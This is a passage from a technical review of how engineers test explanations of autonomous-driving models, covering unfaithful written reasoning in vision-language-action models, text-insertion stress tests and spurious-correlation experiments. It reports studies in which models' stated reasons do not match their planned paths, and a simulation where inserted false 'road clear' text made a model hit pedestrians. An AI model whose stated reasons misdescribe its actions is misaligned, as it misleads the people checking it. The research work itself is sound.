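It is not yet known whether autoencoders trained on driving models learn the same features each time they are retrained. Gagvani and colleagues used one seed, and Motzkus and Bernhard report no repeated training. Their autoencoders have only a few hundred features, which may make the results more consistent, since Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between training runs in smaller autoencoders. In November 2026, Tao and colleagues found public code and trained autoencoders for Gagvani and colleagues' planner but neither for GTRS or iPad, so an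 outsider can't yet easily repeat the analysis of feature 58.

A developer with access to the planner could train ten autoencoders with different seeds, look in each for a direction close to that of feature 58, and repeat the patching test on the traffic-light score. If the feature turns up in most runs with the same effect, it is a reasonable basis for a claim about the planner. If it doesn't, the developer can still test the "car ahead" features as a group, because the region they cover together may be stable across runs even if the individual features vary.

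## Testing the reasons a driving model writes for itself

A vision-language-action model writes a reason for its driving. At the red light, it might write "Stop for the lead vehicle" and then plan a stop. The engineer can read this reason without naming internal features, but still has to test it like any other explanation, because the sentence is an output of the network, just as the trajectory is.

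The way developers train models to write reasons gives grounds to doubt those reasons. For *Alpamayo-R1*, human annotators and language models such as GPT-5 labelled recorded drives with reasons for the human driver's actions, using footage that included the seconds after each decision. The training text therefore explains people's decisions, not the network's. NVIDIA's labelling rules also gave an immediate cause, such as a stopped lead car, priority over a background condition, such as a red light when the car is not first in the queue. A model that learned this rule would write "lead vehicle" in that queue even if the red light had caused its stop.

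### The developers' case for written reasoning

NVIDIA argues that written reasoning improves driving. It fine-tuned one version of a 500-million-parameter model on trajectories alone and another on reasoning and trajectories together. On difficult scenes, the average error of the best of six planned paths was 0.868 metres with reasoning and 0.994 metres without it. In closed-loop simulation of 75 difficult scenarios, training with reasoning reduced the share of cases in which the car left the road from 17 to 11 per cent. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error.

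These results suggest that training on reasons helps, but they don't show that the model uses its sentence when it plans. Learning to write about pedestrians and traffic lights may only improve the internal values that both the sentence and the plan depend on.

NVIDIA also used reinforcement learning to make the model's written reasoning match its planned path. A program translated each path into simple actions, such as stopping or steering left, and compared them with those described in the text. When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, the average reasoning grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement with the path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised it to 0.85. The program compares only actions, not the reasons for them, so "stop for the red light" and "stop for the lead vehicle" would get the same score for the same stop.

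### The decoupling hypothesis

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) propose that a driving model's reasoning and planning are decoupled. In their account, the model plans mainly from text inputs that describe the car's motion and route, and the written reasoning is a by-product. They built a dataset of about 50,000 driving samples with written reasoning, trained versions of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL with different parts left out, and scored the versions on three-second plans.

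| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs, with written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| No written reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No written reasoning and no camera images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Written reasoning and images, but no motion or route | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The table compares separately trained models, so it shows that a model can score well without written reasoning, but not whether a model that writes reasons uses them. Song and colleagues therefore took the frozen model with all inputs and replaced the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The scores barely changed, to 92.39 and 92.17.

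Those scores are too coarse to answer the question. The open-loop score gives full marks for position if the average error is below 8 metres and no more than 30 per cent of the plans are off by more than 6 metres. An edit could shift many paths by a metre or two without changing the score.

In a stronger test, Song and colleagues used a version of the model with additional reinforcement learning. They added a false sideways component to the car's recorded velocity, equal to 10 per cent of its speed. This moved the end of the planned path by 5.89 metres on average, about twice as far as the false velocity alone would have carried the car. In every sample they inspected, mirroring the car's past path from left to right made the planned manoeuvre switch sides too, but the text still gave reasons for the original one.

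The attention weights are weaker evidence. In the last layer, 27 per cent of the attention during planning went to the motion and route inputs, 19 per cent to the written reasoning and less than 2 per cent to the images. Nineteen per cent is not negligible, and attention doesn't measure influence on the plan.

### Editing the written reason

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested four publicly released models without retraining them: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5. They let each model write its reason, edited the text, and made the model plan from the edited version with the same images, motion record and random seed. They used five edits:

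- Delete removes the text.
- Filler replaces it with meaningless characters of the same length.
- Swap inserts the decision sentence from another scene.
- Mistake has a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge right" to "nudge left".
- Negate uses a fixed template to reverse the decision, for example by stating that the path is clear and there is no need to stop.

The effect of edit T in scene s is

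Δ_T(s) = D(a_T, a_self) − D(a_para, a_self),

where a_self is the path planned from the model's own text, a_T the path after the edit, a_para the path after a paraphrase with the same meaning, and D the average distance between two paths.

The paraphrase controls for wording, since a network may react to any change in its text. Suppose that changing "Stop for the lead vehicle" to "Drive on, the lane is clear" moves the path by 0.8 metres, and paraphrasing it as "Halt behind the car in front" moves the path by 0.3 metres. Only the 0.5 metre difference counts as an effect of the meaning.

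The effect of blanking the cameras serves as a scale for the other effects. If blank images move the path by 2.5 metres, an effect of 0.5 metres is 20 per cent as large. Manalu and colleagues ran the tests on 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV, with three random seeds. The table gives the average effects in metres.

| Model (dataset) | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
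|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| ORION (DriveLM) | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

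AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to false text. For ORION, the Mistake edit moved the path slightly less than a paraphrase did. Alpamayo-R1 responded clearly to Mistake but only slightly to Swap and Negate.

Of the four models, only Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to the meaning of its written reason. The three edits that changed its decision had 14 to 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras. Yet deleting the reason moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did. The model apparently plans much the same path without a written reason, but a false one can change the path.

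Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled. That conclusion depends partly on comparing edits to the reasoning with blanking the cameras, which removes everything the model can see, while an edit changes one decision. Blank images are also unfamiliar to the model, a weakness they share with occlusion. The Mistake edit moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which could be enough to turn a stop behind the lead car into a collision. The measure D doesn't record direction, so it can't show whether the path moved the way the false sentence described.

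### Removing the object that the reason names

Editing the text tests whether the sentence influences the plan. For an explanation, it often matters more whether the object named in the sentence influences the plan. If a model writes "Stop for the lead vehicle" and would have kept driving had that vehicle not been there, the sentence is right about the cause, even if the model never used the sentence to plan.

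Manalu and colleagues therefore removed the named object from the camera images and let the model write a new reason and plan a new path. Their image editor also erased shadows and reflections. They corrected the objects' outlines by hand and discarded images with visible traces, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. They did not run this test on ORION, because most DriveLM scenes lacked a single removable object of this kind.

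None of the new reasons implied that the removed object was still there, but the new paths did not always match the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed roughly the same.

The paper doesn't report how many of these mismatches occurred or how far the paths moved on average. The text clearly depends on the images, but no longer mentioning an object that is no longer visible is an easy test to pass. It is still unclear how often the named object had influenced the plan.

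### Comparing the text with the path

An engineer can also check the unedited output for contradictions between the reason and the path. Manalu and colleagues took scenes in which the reason specified left or right and recorded which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. The paths of Alpamayo-1.5 (71 of 155) and Alpamayo-R1 (59 of 121) matched no more often than expected by chance.

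The test may underrate the Alpamayo models, because a car that nudges right around a truck on a left-hand bend can still finish to the left of where it started. It may also overrate AutoVLA, which receives a driving instruction that could determine the text and the path separately. That would fit AutoVLA's weak response to most false decisions.

In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), researchers labelled 150 outputs of Alpamayo-1.5 by hand. They judged a third of the reasons unreliable, and even when the reason was reliable, the path was inconsistent with it in 26 per cent of cases. They propose automatically checking for such contradictions while the car is driving. The check would be useful whether or not the text causes the path.

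### Is the text decorative, or do the cameras outweigh it?

If a model's driving changes little when an engineer replaces its sentence with a false one, the text could play no part in planning. Or the model could use the text but give more weight to its cameras when the two conflict, as a safe model should. For example, a car should stop at a red light even if an engineer has changed its sentence to "The light is green".

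The second reading is unlikely for Song and colleagues' models. Replacing the camera images with a contradictory scene changed the scores as little as replacing the written decision did, so the images can hardly have outweighed the text. Both readings remain possible for the models that Manalu and colleagues tested, because blanking the cameras had a large effect.

An engineer can separate them by repeating the same text edits while varying how clearly the cameras show the relevant object. At the junction, the lane ahead should be empty, since a stationary car would be a reason to stop regardless of the light. The engineer keeps the car's recorded speed the same and makes the traffic light progressively harder to see, for example with glare or a passing lorry. At each stage, the model plans once from "The light is red, so stop" and once from "The light is green, so continue". The engineer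 measures the difference in forward distance between the two plans, then repeats the test with the words shuffled.

| Condition | If the text is decorative | If the cameras outweigh the text |
|---|---|---|
| Light clearly visible | Little difference | Little difference |
| Light hidden | Little difference | The car stops for "red" and continues for "green" |
| Light hidden, words shuffled | Little difference | Little difference |

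The usual experiment, in the first row, can't distinguish the two explanations, but the one in the second row can. The third checks that any difference comes from the meaning of the sentence and not from particular words.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this design. It inserted text into frozen models driving in the CARLA simulator, after confirming that reinserting a model's own text changed nothing. On an empty road, text about a car ahead made Alpamayo-1.5 plan to travel 0.39 metres less over two seconds, while text telling it to accelerate added 0.08 metres. When the text about a car was inserted repeatedly as the model drove, it covered 20 metres less than normal over six seconds. This is strong evidence that the text affects how Alpamayo-1.5 drives.

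Nguyen and colleagues then put real obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text stating that the road was clear. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. But the model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. Without the false text, it always stopped. So the camera images outweighed the text only when the obstacle was hard to miss. They caution that Alpamayo-1.5 learned from real footage, so simulated images probably weaken its vision and exaggerate the effect of the text.

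ORION, which did train on CARLA, produced text that agreed with its actions more often than that of either Alpamayo model. But text that had originally accompanied braking shortened its planned path by 0.437 metres on average, while the same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.846 metres. The text affects ORION's plan, but apparently not through its meaning. A change in the path after a reason is edited is therefore not enough to show that the model follows its reasoning.

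In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report a conflicting result for Alpamayo-1.5. They gave it contradictory reasons while hiding different inputs, and its path never changed, even without images. Another model, OpenREAD, changed its path only when the images were missing, as a model that gives more weight to its cameras would. However, this test used a single scene, while the effects that Manalu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues found in Alpamayo-1.5 are based on much more data. Neither of those two studies varied the visibility of the same object in real footage.

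### Training a model to write more consistent reasons

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. NVIDIA's lower planning errors are evidence only that the reasoning is functional.

Foutter and colleagues tested whether driving and written reasons improve together by using 200 samples to compare versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. A human annotator judged whether the two versions' reasons differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The later version often planned a more accurate path even when its reasoning was unchanged or worse. Better driving is therefore poor evidence of better reasons, although this comparison doesn't test whether either version used its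 written reasons to plan the path.

Foutter and colleagues then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to detect inconsistencies between the scene, the steps of the written reasoning and the path. They used its verdicts as rewards to train their own driving model further. On about 20,000 scenarios from Germany, a country absent from the training data, 61.4 per cent of the resulting model's outputs were consistent throughout. The figure was 57.5 per cent for a model rewarded for reasoning similar to an expert's, and 43.4 per cent for one trained only for accurate paths. The paper reports these differences as gains of 4 and 18 per cent in faithfulness, but they are percentage points. The resulting model's average path error was 4.32 metres, slightly higher than the 4.17 metres of the model trained only for accuracy.

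The gains are in consistency, which Foutter and colleagues acknowledge is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, since the model can still plan its path without using the text. Google's Gemini model also supplied the labels that trained Pinocchio and judged the final results, so the training may partly have taught the driving model to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly.

They also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The new model's reasoning and path were both appropriate to the hazard in 7.6 per cent of them, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5. The 1.6-fold improvement that the paper reports is therefore a difference of about five scenes against three.

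This remedy is not post-hoc, because it changes the model's parameters and so how it drives. If a developer retrained the model that stopped at the red light, the retrained model's reasons would not explain the original model's stop. The developer would also have to repeat the text edits and object removals on the retrained model.

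## Testing whether a driving model relies on a spurious correlation

An engineer who suspects that the model at the junction uses the lead car as a stand-in for the red light can check by experiment, without changing the model. The explanation methods described so far supply the suspicion. Editing many scenes and counting the changed decisions then shows whether the suspicion is right and how often the fault would matter. The procedure has six steps:

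1. Collect suspicions from explanations, from the model's errors and from things that tend to occur together in the training data.
2. State one suspicion as a prediction about what the model will do when something in the scene changes.
3. Make that change in many scenes and count the changed decisions.
4. Make a control edit, which changes something that shouldn't matter, and count again.
5. Let the model drive through similar situations in closed loop.
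6. Decide on a repair, and repeat the test on the repaired model.

### Stating a suspicion as a prediction

Several methods can suggest that a driving model relies on the car ahead to judge the traffic light. A saliency map may be bright over the lead car, a counterfactual image may show the car fading away, and an internal "car ahead" feature may influence the traffic-light score. Counting how often red lights and stopped cars appear together also helps. In the surrogate example, 2,800 of the 3,000 red-light frames showed a stationary car ahead.

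The prediction has to be specific enough to turn out wrong. "The model depends too much on other cars" fits almost any result. A better prediction is "If the lead car is removed while the light is red, the model will drive on more often than if a parked car is removed." Before running the model, the engineer should also write down which scenes to use, how large an effect would justify a repair, and what counts as driving on, such as a planned path that crosses the stop line within six seconds. Someone who makes these choices after seeing the results can easily make ones that confirm the suspicion.

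Removing an object from an image and adding one can lead to different conclusions about what a model relies on. Zablocki and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects red metal objects. Removing red objects from a picture changed its decision, but adding a red object that wasn't metal did not. An engineer who tried only removal might conclude that any red object was enough for a detection.

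Removing the lead car at the junction shows whether the model's stopping depends on that car, but not whether the model treats it as an obstacle or as a sign that the light is red. To find out, the engineer can add a stationary car in the next lane at a green light. That car isn't in the way, so a model that stops is probably using it as a sign of a red light.

### Choosing the scenes and the control edit

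The test needs scenes in which the model's original output is to stop, the traffic light is visible and applies to the car's own lane, and the car is still moving. Using a moving car avoids the inertia problem.

The control edit should disturb the image about as much as the main edit, which removes the lead car. Removing a van parked at the kerb, at a similar distance, requires filling in a similar area. Removing a distant litter bin would leave fewer flaws in the image, so it would make the effect of removing the lead car look too large.

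In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues show why a control is necessary. They trained a classifier on computer-generated pictures of two invented animals, which let them change one attribute at a time without editing flaws. Changing the animal's colour, which was correlated with the right answer in the training data, reversed 7.1 per cent of the decisions, but changing the background colour, which was unrelated to the answer, still reversed 2.6 per cent.

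The two effects differed more in direction than in frequency. Changing the colour explained 75 per cent of the variation in how far the classifier's output moved, while changing the background explained less than 1 per cent. An engineer should therefore record whether the decision changed, and how far and in which direction the planned path moved.

### A worked example

Suppose an engineer removes the lead car from 200 red-light scenes and the model drives on in 30 of them. In another 200 scenes of the same kind, the engineer removes an irrelevant parked vehicle, and the model drives on in 4. The rates are 15 and 2 per cent, so the difference is 13 percentage points. Its standard error is

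√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂] = √[0.15 × 0.85/200 + 0.02 × 0.98/200] ≈ 0.027.

The 95 per cent interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 to 18 percentage points. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance or to editing flaws that affect both kinds of edit equally.

That interval assumes that the 400 scenes are independent and that the engineer tested only one suspicion. If each group contains ten scenes from each of 20 junctions, and results from the same junction have a correlation of 0.2, the interval widens to about 4 to 22 points. If this was one of 20 suspicions the engineer tested, a simple correction for the number of tests widens the original interval to about 5 to 21 points. Applying both edits to the same 200 scenes would rule out the possibility that one group happened to contain easier junctions.

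The engineer should then look at the 30 scenes one by one. In some, driving on may be legal, for instance where local rules allow a turn on red. If most of the remaining scenes show a distant light or a low sun, the model may fail only when lights are hard to see. The other 170 scenes don't rule out reliance on a spurious correlation, because the model may have stopped for crossing traffic or for a second car further ahead.

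To help with that problem, the engineer can also turn the light green after removing the lead car. If the model then drives on in 190 scenes, compared with 30 at red, the light has a large effect and the lead car is only a partial substitute for it. If it drives on in only 35, something else is stopping it in most scenes, and the engineer learns little about the light.

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar count for image classifiers, called the spurious score. The researchers take images without the suspicious signal, add it, and measure how often the classifier switches to the class that the signal accompanied in training. They call a model spurious if it scores above 0.85 and normal if it scores below 0.1. The driving model in the example would score 0.15, close to normal by that standard.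 But the threshold has to depend on the harm that the fault could cause, and running even a few per cent of red lights is unacceptable.

### Confirming the result in closed loop

An edited frame tests only one plan, but the model makes a new plan several times a second. A model that doesn't brake in the edited frame may still brake when the light is closer and larger in the image. The engineer therefore builds simulator routes with red lights and empty lanes, adds matching routes with a car in front, and counts the red lights the model runs on each set. Real recordings of red lights with no car ahead are also worth collecting, even if there are few, because they need no editing.

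Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, ran closed-loop tests of this kind in the CARLA simulator. Their model, DriveInsight, combines camera and laser data into a view from above. The simulator supplies other facts, such as the colour of the traffic light, as separate inputs. The researchers set one input at a time to zero and let the model drive.

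| Input removed | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.30 |
| Detailed route | 20.64 |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 |
| View from above | 51.66 |
| Current speed | 88.61 |
| Past speeds | 93.92 |
| List of obstacles | 94.86 |
| Navigation command | 96.61 |

DriveInsight clearly uses the traffic-light input. When Li and colleagues changed a green light to red, the car braked before the stop line. Hiding inputs is a fairer test here than in most cases, because the model was trained with inputs randomly missing.

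The small effect of removing the obstacle list is harder to interpret, because the view from above also shows the obstacles and the model could still avoid them. Li and colleagues nevertheless call such inputs insignificant. The score even rose slightly without the navigation command, which suggests that differences of about a point mean little.

### Shortcuts through the car's own behaviour

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a shortcut based on a dashboard light. Suppose the camera shows both the road and the dashboard, and the light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model trained to copy the driver can learn to brake when the light is on. It will match the recordings closely, but when it drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so it may never start braking. Covering the dashboard makes the model drive better, even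 though it has less information.

Causal confusion is the mistake of treating something that merely accompanies an action as its cause, such as a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Letting two models drive, one with the dashboard visible and one without, can reveal this mistake. Comparing their errors on recorded data can't, because seeing the light lowers the first model's error.

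The car's own past motion can play the same role as the dashboard light. A car that has been braking for half a second will usually keep braking, so a model can predict the driver's next action from the last one, using little information about the road. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem, and Jeon and colleagues cite it as evidence that a model can do well on standard benchmarks using only information about its own car. About three-quarters of the scenes in nuScenes show straight driving, where continuing as before is nearly always close to what the driver did.

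An engineer can look for this shortcut by giving the model a false speed. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on VAD-tiny, a planner that works from camera images and the car's recorded motion. With the correct speed, its planned positions were on average 0.74 metres from the recorded ones. The error rose to 6.94 metres when the speed was set to zero, and to 18.31 metres when it was set to 100 metres per second.

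These numbers show that VAD-tiny depends heavily on the speed input, but some of this dependence may be legitimate, because any planner needs to know its speed to work out where the car will be in three seconds. The dependence becomes a shortcut when the model uses its own motion instead of the road ahead. In a harmless case, Li and colleagues fixed DriveInsight's speed input at 10 metres per second, and the car accelerated but still steered around obstacles. So the engineer should also keep the speed correct and change the scene, as Yang, Huang and colleagues did when they removed pedestrians and found that planners hardly reacted.

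### Shortcuts through other road users

In *CausalAgents* (2024), Sun, Roelofs and colleagues tested models that forecast traffic, using recordings from Waymo. People labelled the road users who could have influenced the driver of the recording car, and the researchers deleted all the others. This should have made almost no difference, but the models' forecast errors changed by 25 to 38 per cent.

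The labels make this a direct test for spurious correlations because they separate the road users who matter from those who don't. But a labeller may overlook a car that the driver was watching, which limits the test. A forecasting model also doesn't drive, so the changes in its error don't show what would happen on the road.

Jeon and colleagues trained one driving model by behaviour cloning and another by reinforcement learning. Both models receive lists of vehicles and map points instead of images, so removing a vehicle leaves no trace in the input. The researchers deleted vehicles at random from 10,000 scenes, then let the models drive in the GPUDrive simulator.

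Both models left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals when all other vehicles were removed, although an empty road should be easier to drive on. Under normal conditions, the reinforcement-learning model had reached its goal in about 99 per cent of scenes. Performance fell less for models trained on more data. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the models partly rely on spurious correlations with other vehicles, probably because the training data contain few cars driving alone.

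The models may instead cope badly with unfamiliar input, such as an empty vehicle list. That would still be a fault, since cars do meet empty roads, but it should be described differently. An engineer could test which explanation is right by keeping the same number of vehicles and moving them to places where they can't affect the car. If driving recovers, the model needs vehicles to be present but not in any particular place. If it doesn't, the model may have been using their positions, perhaps to judge where the lane goes.

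The experiment also provides no evidence about red lights. Jeon and colleagues left out scenes with traffic lights because GPUDrive could not replay them properly.

### Late warnings before a collision

Jeon and colleagues next tested whether the models predict what other vehicles will do. They divided the area around the car into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide, and trained linear probes to identify which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later.

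With more training data, the probes' advantage over raw inputs became concentrated on vehicles that would stay close to the car. But the models did not clearly separate nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away, the distinction that matters most for avoiding a crash.

They then compared the probe's output in the last four seconds before simulated collisions with its average over whole drives. In the behaviour-cloning model, the signal stayed weak and spread out until about one second before impact, when it rose clearly in the squares near the car. The reinforcement-learning model showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that many squares had too few cases to analyse.

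One second is too late to avoid many collisions, so the finding is worrying if the probe accurately reflects what the model has computed. The probe for the behaviour-cloning model was weak, with an F1 score below 10 per cent for other vehicles, compared with more than 50 per cent for the car's own future position. A model could encode an early warning in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The analysis also covers only drives that ended in a collision. If the signal rises just as late when the model avoids a crash, its lateness doesn't explain the failures.

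### Correcting a prediction inside the model

To test whether these predictions affect planning, Jeon and colleagues changed them. They took the early-layer activations of one vehicle, gₒ, and pushed them towards a chosen future position l:

gₒ′ = gₒ + (α/|S|) Σₛ wₗˢ.

Here wₗˢ is the probe's direction for position l at future time s, |S| is the number of future times, and α sets the strength of the push. They then used a second probe, on a later layer, to read where the model planned to take its own car.

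In some scenes, the researchers moved the other vehicle's predicted position into the car's path to see whether the plan would change to avoid it. In others, they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one. They also included SMART, a model that forecasts the paths of several vehicles. The table shows how often the decoded plan changed as intended.

| Model | Conflict introduced | Wrong prediction corrected | Total |
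|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The totals are all a little over 60 per cent, which is good evidence that information about other vehicles affects the plan. They are weaker evidence for the paper's claim that correcting mistaken predictions leads to safer plans, because most cases involved no correction. Corrections worked in 20 of 34 cases across the three models. In two of SMART's published failures, the plan turned the wrong way after the correction.

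The results also concern only the decoded plan, which a probe reads from internal values. Nobody let the car drive with the altered activations, so the decoded plan could have changed while the steering stayed the same. Jeon and colleagues show a few examples in which pushing towards a random position left the plan unchanged or made it worse, but they don't report how often that happened. Without that count, it is hard to say how much of the 60 per cent any push of the same size would have achieved.

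The behaviour-cloning model changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases that called for it, but sped up in only 4 of 15. An engineer using this test could therefore miss the lead-car shortcut. If the model rarely plans to speed up after such an edit, erasing the lead car internally might have no visible effect, even if the car caused the stop.

### Can people find a fault from explanations?

The procedure begins with someone noticing a suspicious pattern, and experiments have had mixed results on how well explanations help people do that. The most encouraging result comes from the right-turn classifier that Zemni and colleagues had trained to respond to vehicles on the wrong side of the road. They did not tell participants about the fault. Zablocki reports that 65 per cent of the 20 people who saw OCTET's counterfactual images found it, compared with none of the 20 who had no explanations. The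 group with explanations predicted 70 per cent of the classifier's decisions correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the group without.

With only 20 people in each group, the true rates are uncertain. Thirteen out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 43 and 82 per cent, and none out of 20 is compatible with a rate as high as 17 per cent. These ranges are still far apart, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

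Zablocki reports a detection rate of 100 per cent for GIFT's written explanations but does not say how many people were tested. GIFT's list of tested reasons includes "dense traffic in left lane", so readers have little left to work out for themselves. The rate mainly reflects how well GIFT put the fault into words.

Adebayo and colleagues got much less encouraging results. They planted three signals in medical images and dog photographs: a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. In their user study, 200 people rated whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model. Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

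| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how strongly a model's output depends on a concept the user has defined, such as "striped pattern". They were the only explanation that led people to reject the faulty model, and only after a warning. Without a warning, explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, which suggests some doubt but not rejection.

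Adebayo and colleagues also found that saliency maps highlight features the model does not rely on. They compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the planted tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag, and from 0.41 to 0.81 for models that were shown the same tag but did not rely on it. A bright patch on a suspicious object is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it. For the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

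Sixt and colleagues compared counterfactuals with a stronger baseline than no explanation. They recruited 240 people online and kept the answers of 192. Participants had to decide which of five attributes of invented animals mattered to a classifier. One group saw counterfactual images, another saw automatically discovered concepts, and the baseline group saw only 50 ordinary pictures, sorted by how strongly the classifier favoured one animal or the other.

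| Attribute | Matters to the classifier? | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with sorted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | Yes | 100% | 85.9% |
| Colour of the animal | Yes | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Shape of the blocks | Yes | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background colour | No | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | No | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| Average | | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The difference in the averages was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals helped people notice the colour bias, which was hard to see in the sorted pictures. People did worse with counterfactuals on the background because the generator also changed it slightly, and some took that change as a reason for the model's decision. The concept group got about 32 per cent right, worse than guessing.

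*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviews user studies, most of which used tables of data instead of images, and finds mixed support for counterfactuals. In one study, people followed a program's advice even when it was wrong.

### What differs between the studies

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different comparison groups. The OCTET study compared counterfactuals with no explanation, while Sixt and colleagues compared them with a display designed to reveal patterns. Counterfactuals could easily be more useful than no explanation but no better than such a display. An easy first step for an engineer is therefore to arrange the red-light scenes in a row by how hard the model brakes and look at what changes along it.

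The tasks also differed. Sixt and colleagues gave participants a list of attributes to judge, so nobody had to think of the colour bias unaided, as Adebayo and colleagues' unwarned participants had to do with the fault in their model. The unwarned participants also had to rate the model as a whole, which is a less direct measure of whether they had noticed the fault. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people would call a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

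The results also depend on the kind of fault, since vehicles on the left are easier to see and name than a slight blur. A counterfactual generator can show the fault directly by adding vehicles on the left, whereas a saliency map can reveal a tag only if the image being explained contains one. None of the studies used a full planner or asked professional safety engineers to look for a fault. OCTET and GIFT also tested their own methods, on a fault that those methods were well suited to show.

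People's reasoning caused some of the errors. Many participants in the study by Sixt and colleagues expected a relevant attribute to match the decision in every picture, and most of those who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. A reviewer could easily make the same mistake with the driving model in the worked example, which drove through the red light in 30 edited scenes and stopped in 170. A reviewer who looked at five of these 200 scenes at random would have about a 44 per cent chance of seeing no fault.

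### Repairing the model

The most direct fix is to add training data that break the correlation. If the model relies on the lead car to stop at red lights, the developer can add recordings or simulations of red lights with no car ahead. Editing the lead car out of existing images is cheaper, but if every edited image has a faint blur where the car was, the model can learn to stop for the blur. The developer should therefore test the retrained model on real scenes, or at least on images made with a different editor.

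A developer can also change how the model learns. Tang and colleagues added modules to VAD-tiny that aim to remove correlations caused by the driving context. In their example, other cars brake mostly at junctions, so a model may learn to slow down at every junction, even an empty one. Their method builds on a formula from causal theory:

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_z P(Y | S, z) P(z),

where S is what the model has detected, Y the plan and z the context. The formula weights each context by how common it is overall, and not by how often it accompanies S.

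Suppose a driver slows for a braking car 90 per cent of the time at junctions and 60 per cent of the time elsewhere. If three-quarters of braking cars in the data are at junctions, the ordinary average is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6, or about 83 per cent. If junctions make up only a fifth of all driving, weighting the two rates by that share gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 66 per cent. The ordinary average is higher because braking cars are concentrated at junctions, where the driver slows more often.

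A network has no ready-made list of contexts, so Tang and colleagues grouped the activations of a trained VAD model into 19 typical patterns. The new modules estimate how much of an internal value these patterns predict and subtract part of that amount. The 19 patterns may not capture the contexts that cause shortcuts, so the evidence has to come from tests of the finished model.

| Test | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
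|---|---|---|
| Average error, correct speed | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Average error, speed set to zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |
| Average error, speed set to 100 m/s | 18.31 m | 6.01 m |
| Average error on turns | 1.07 m | 0.69 m |
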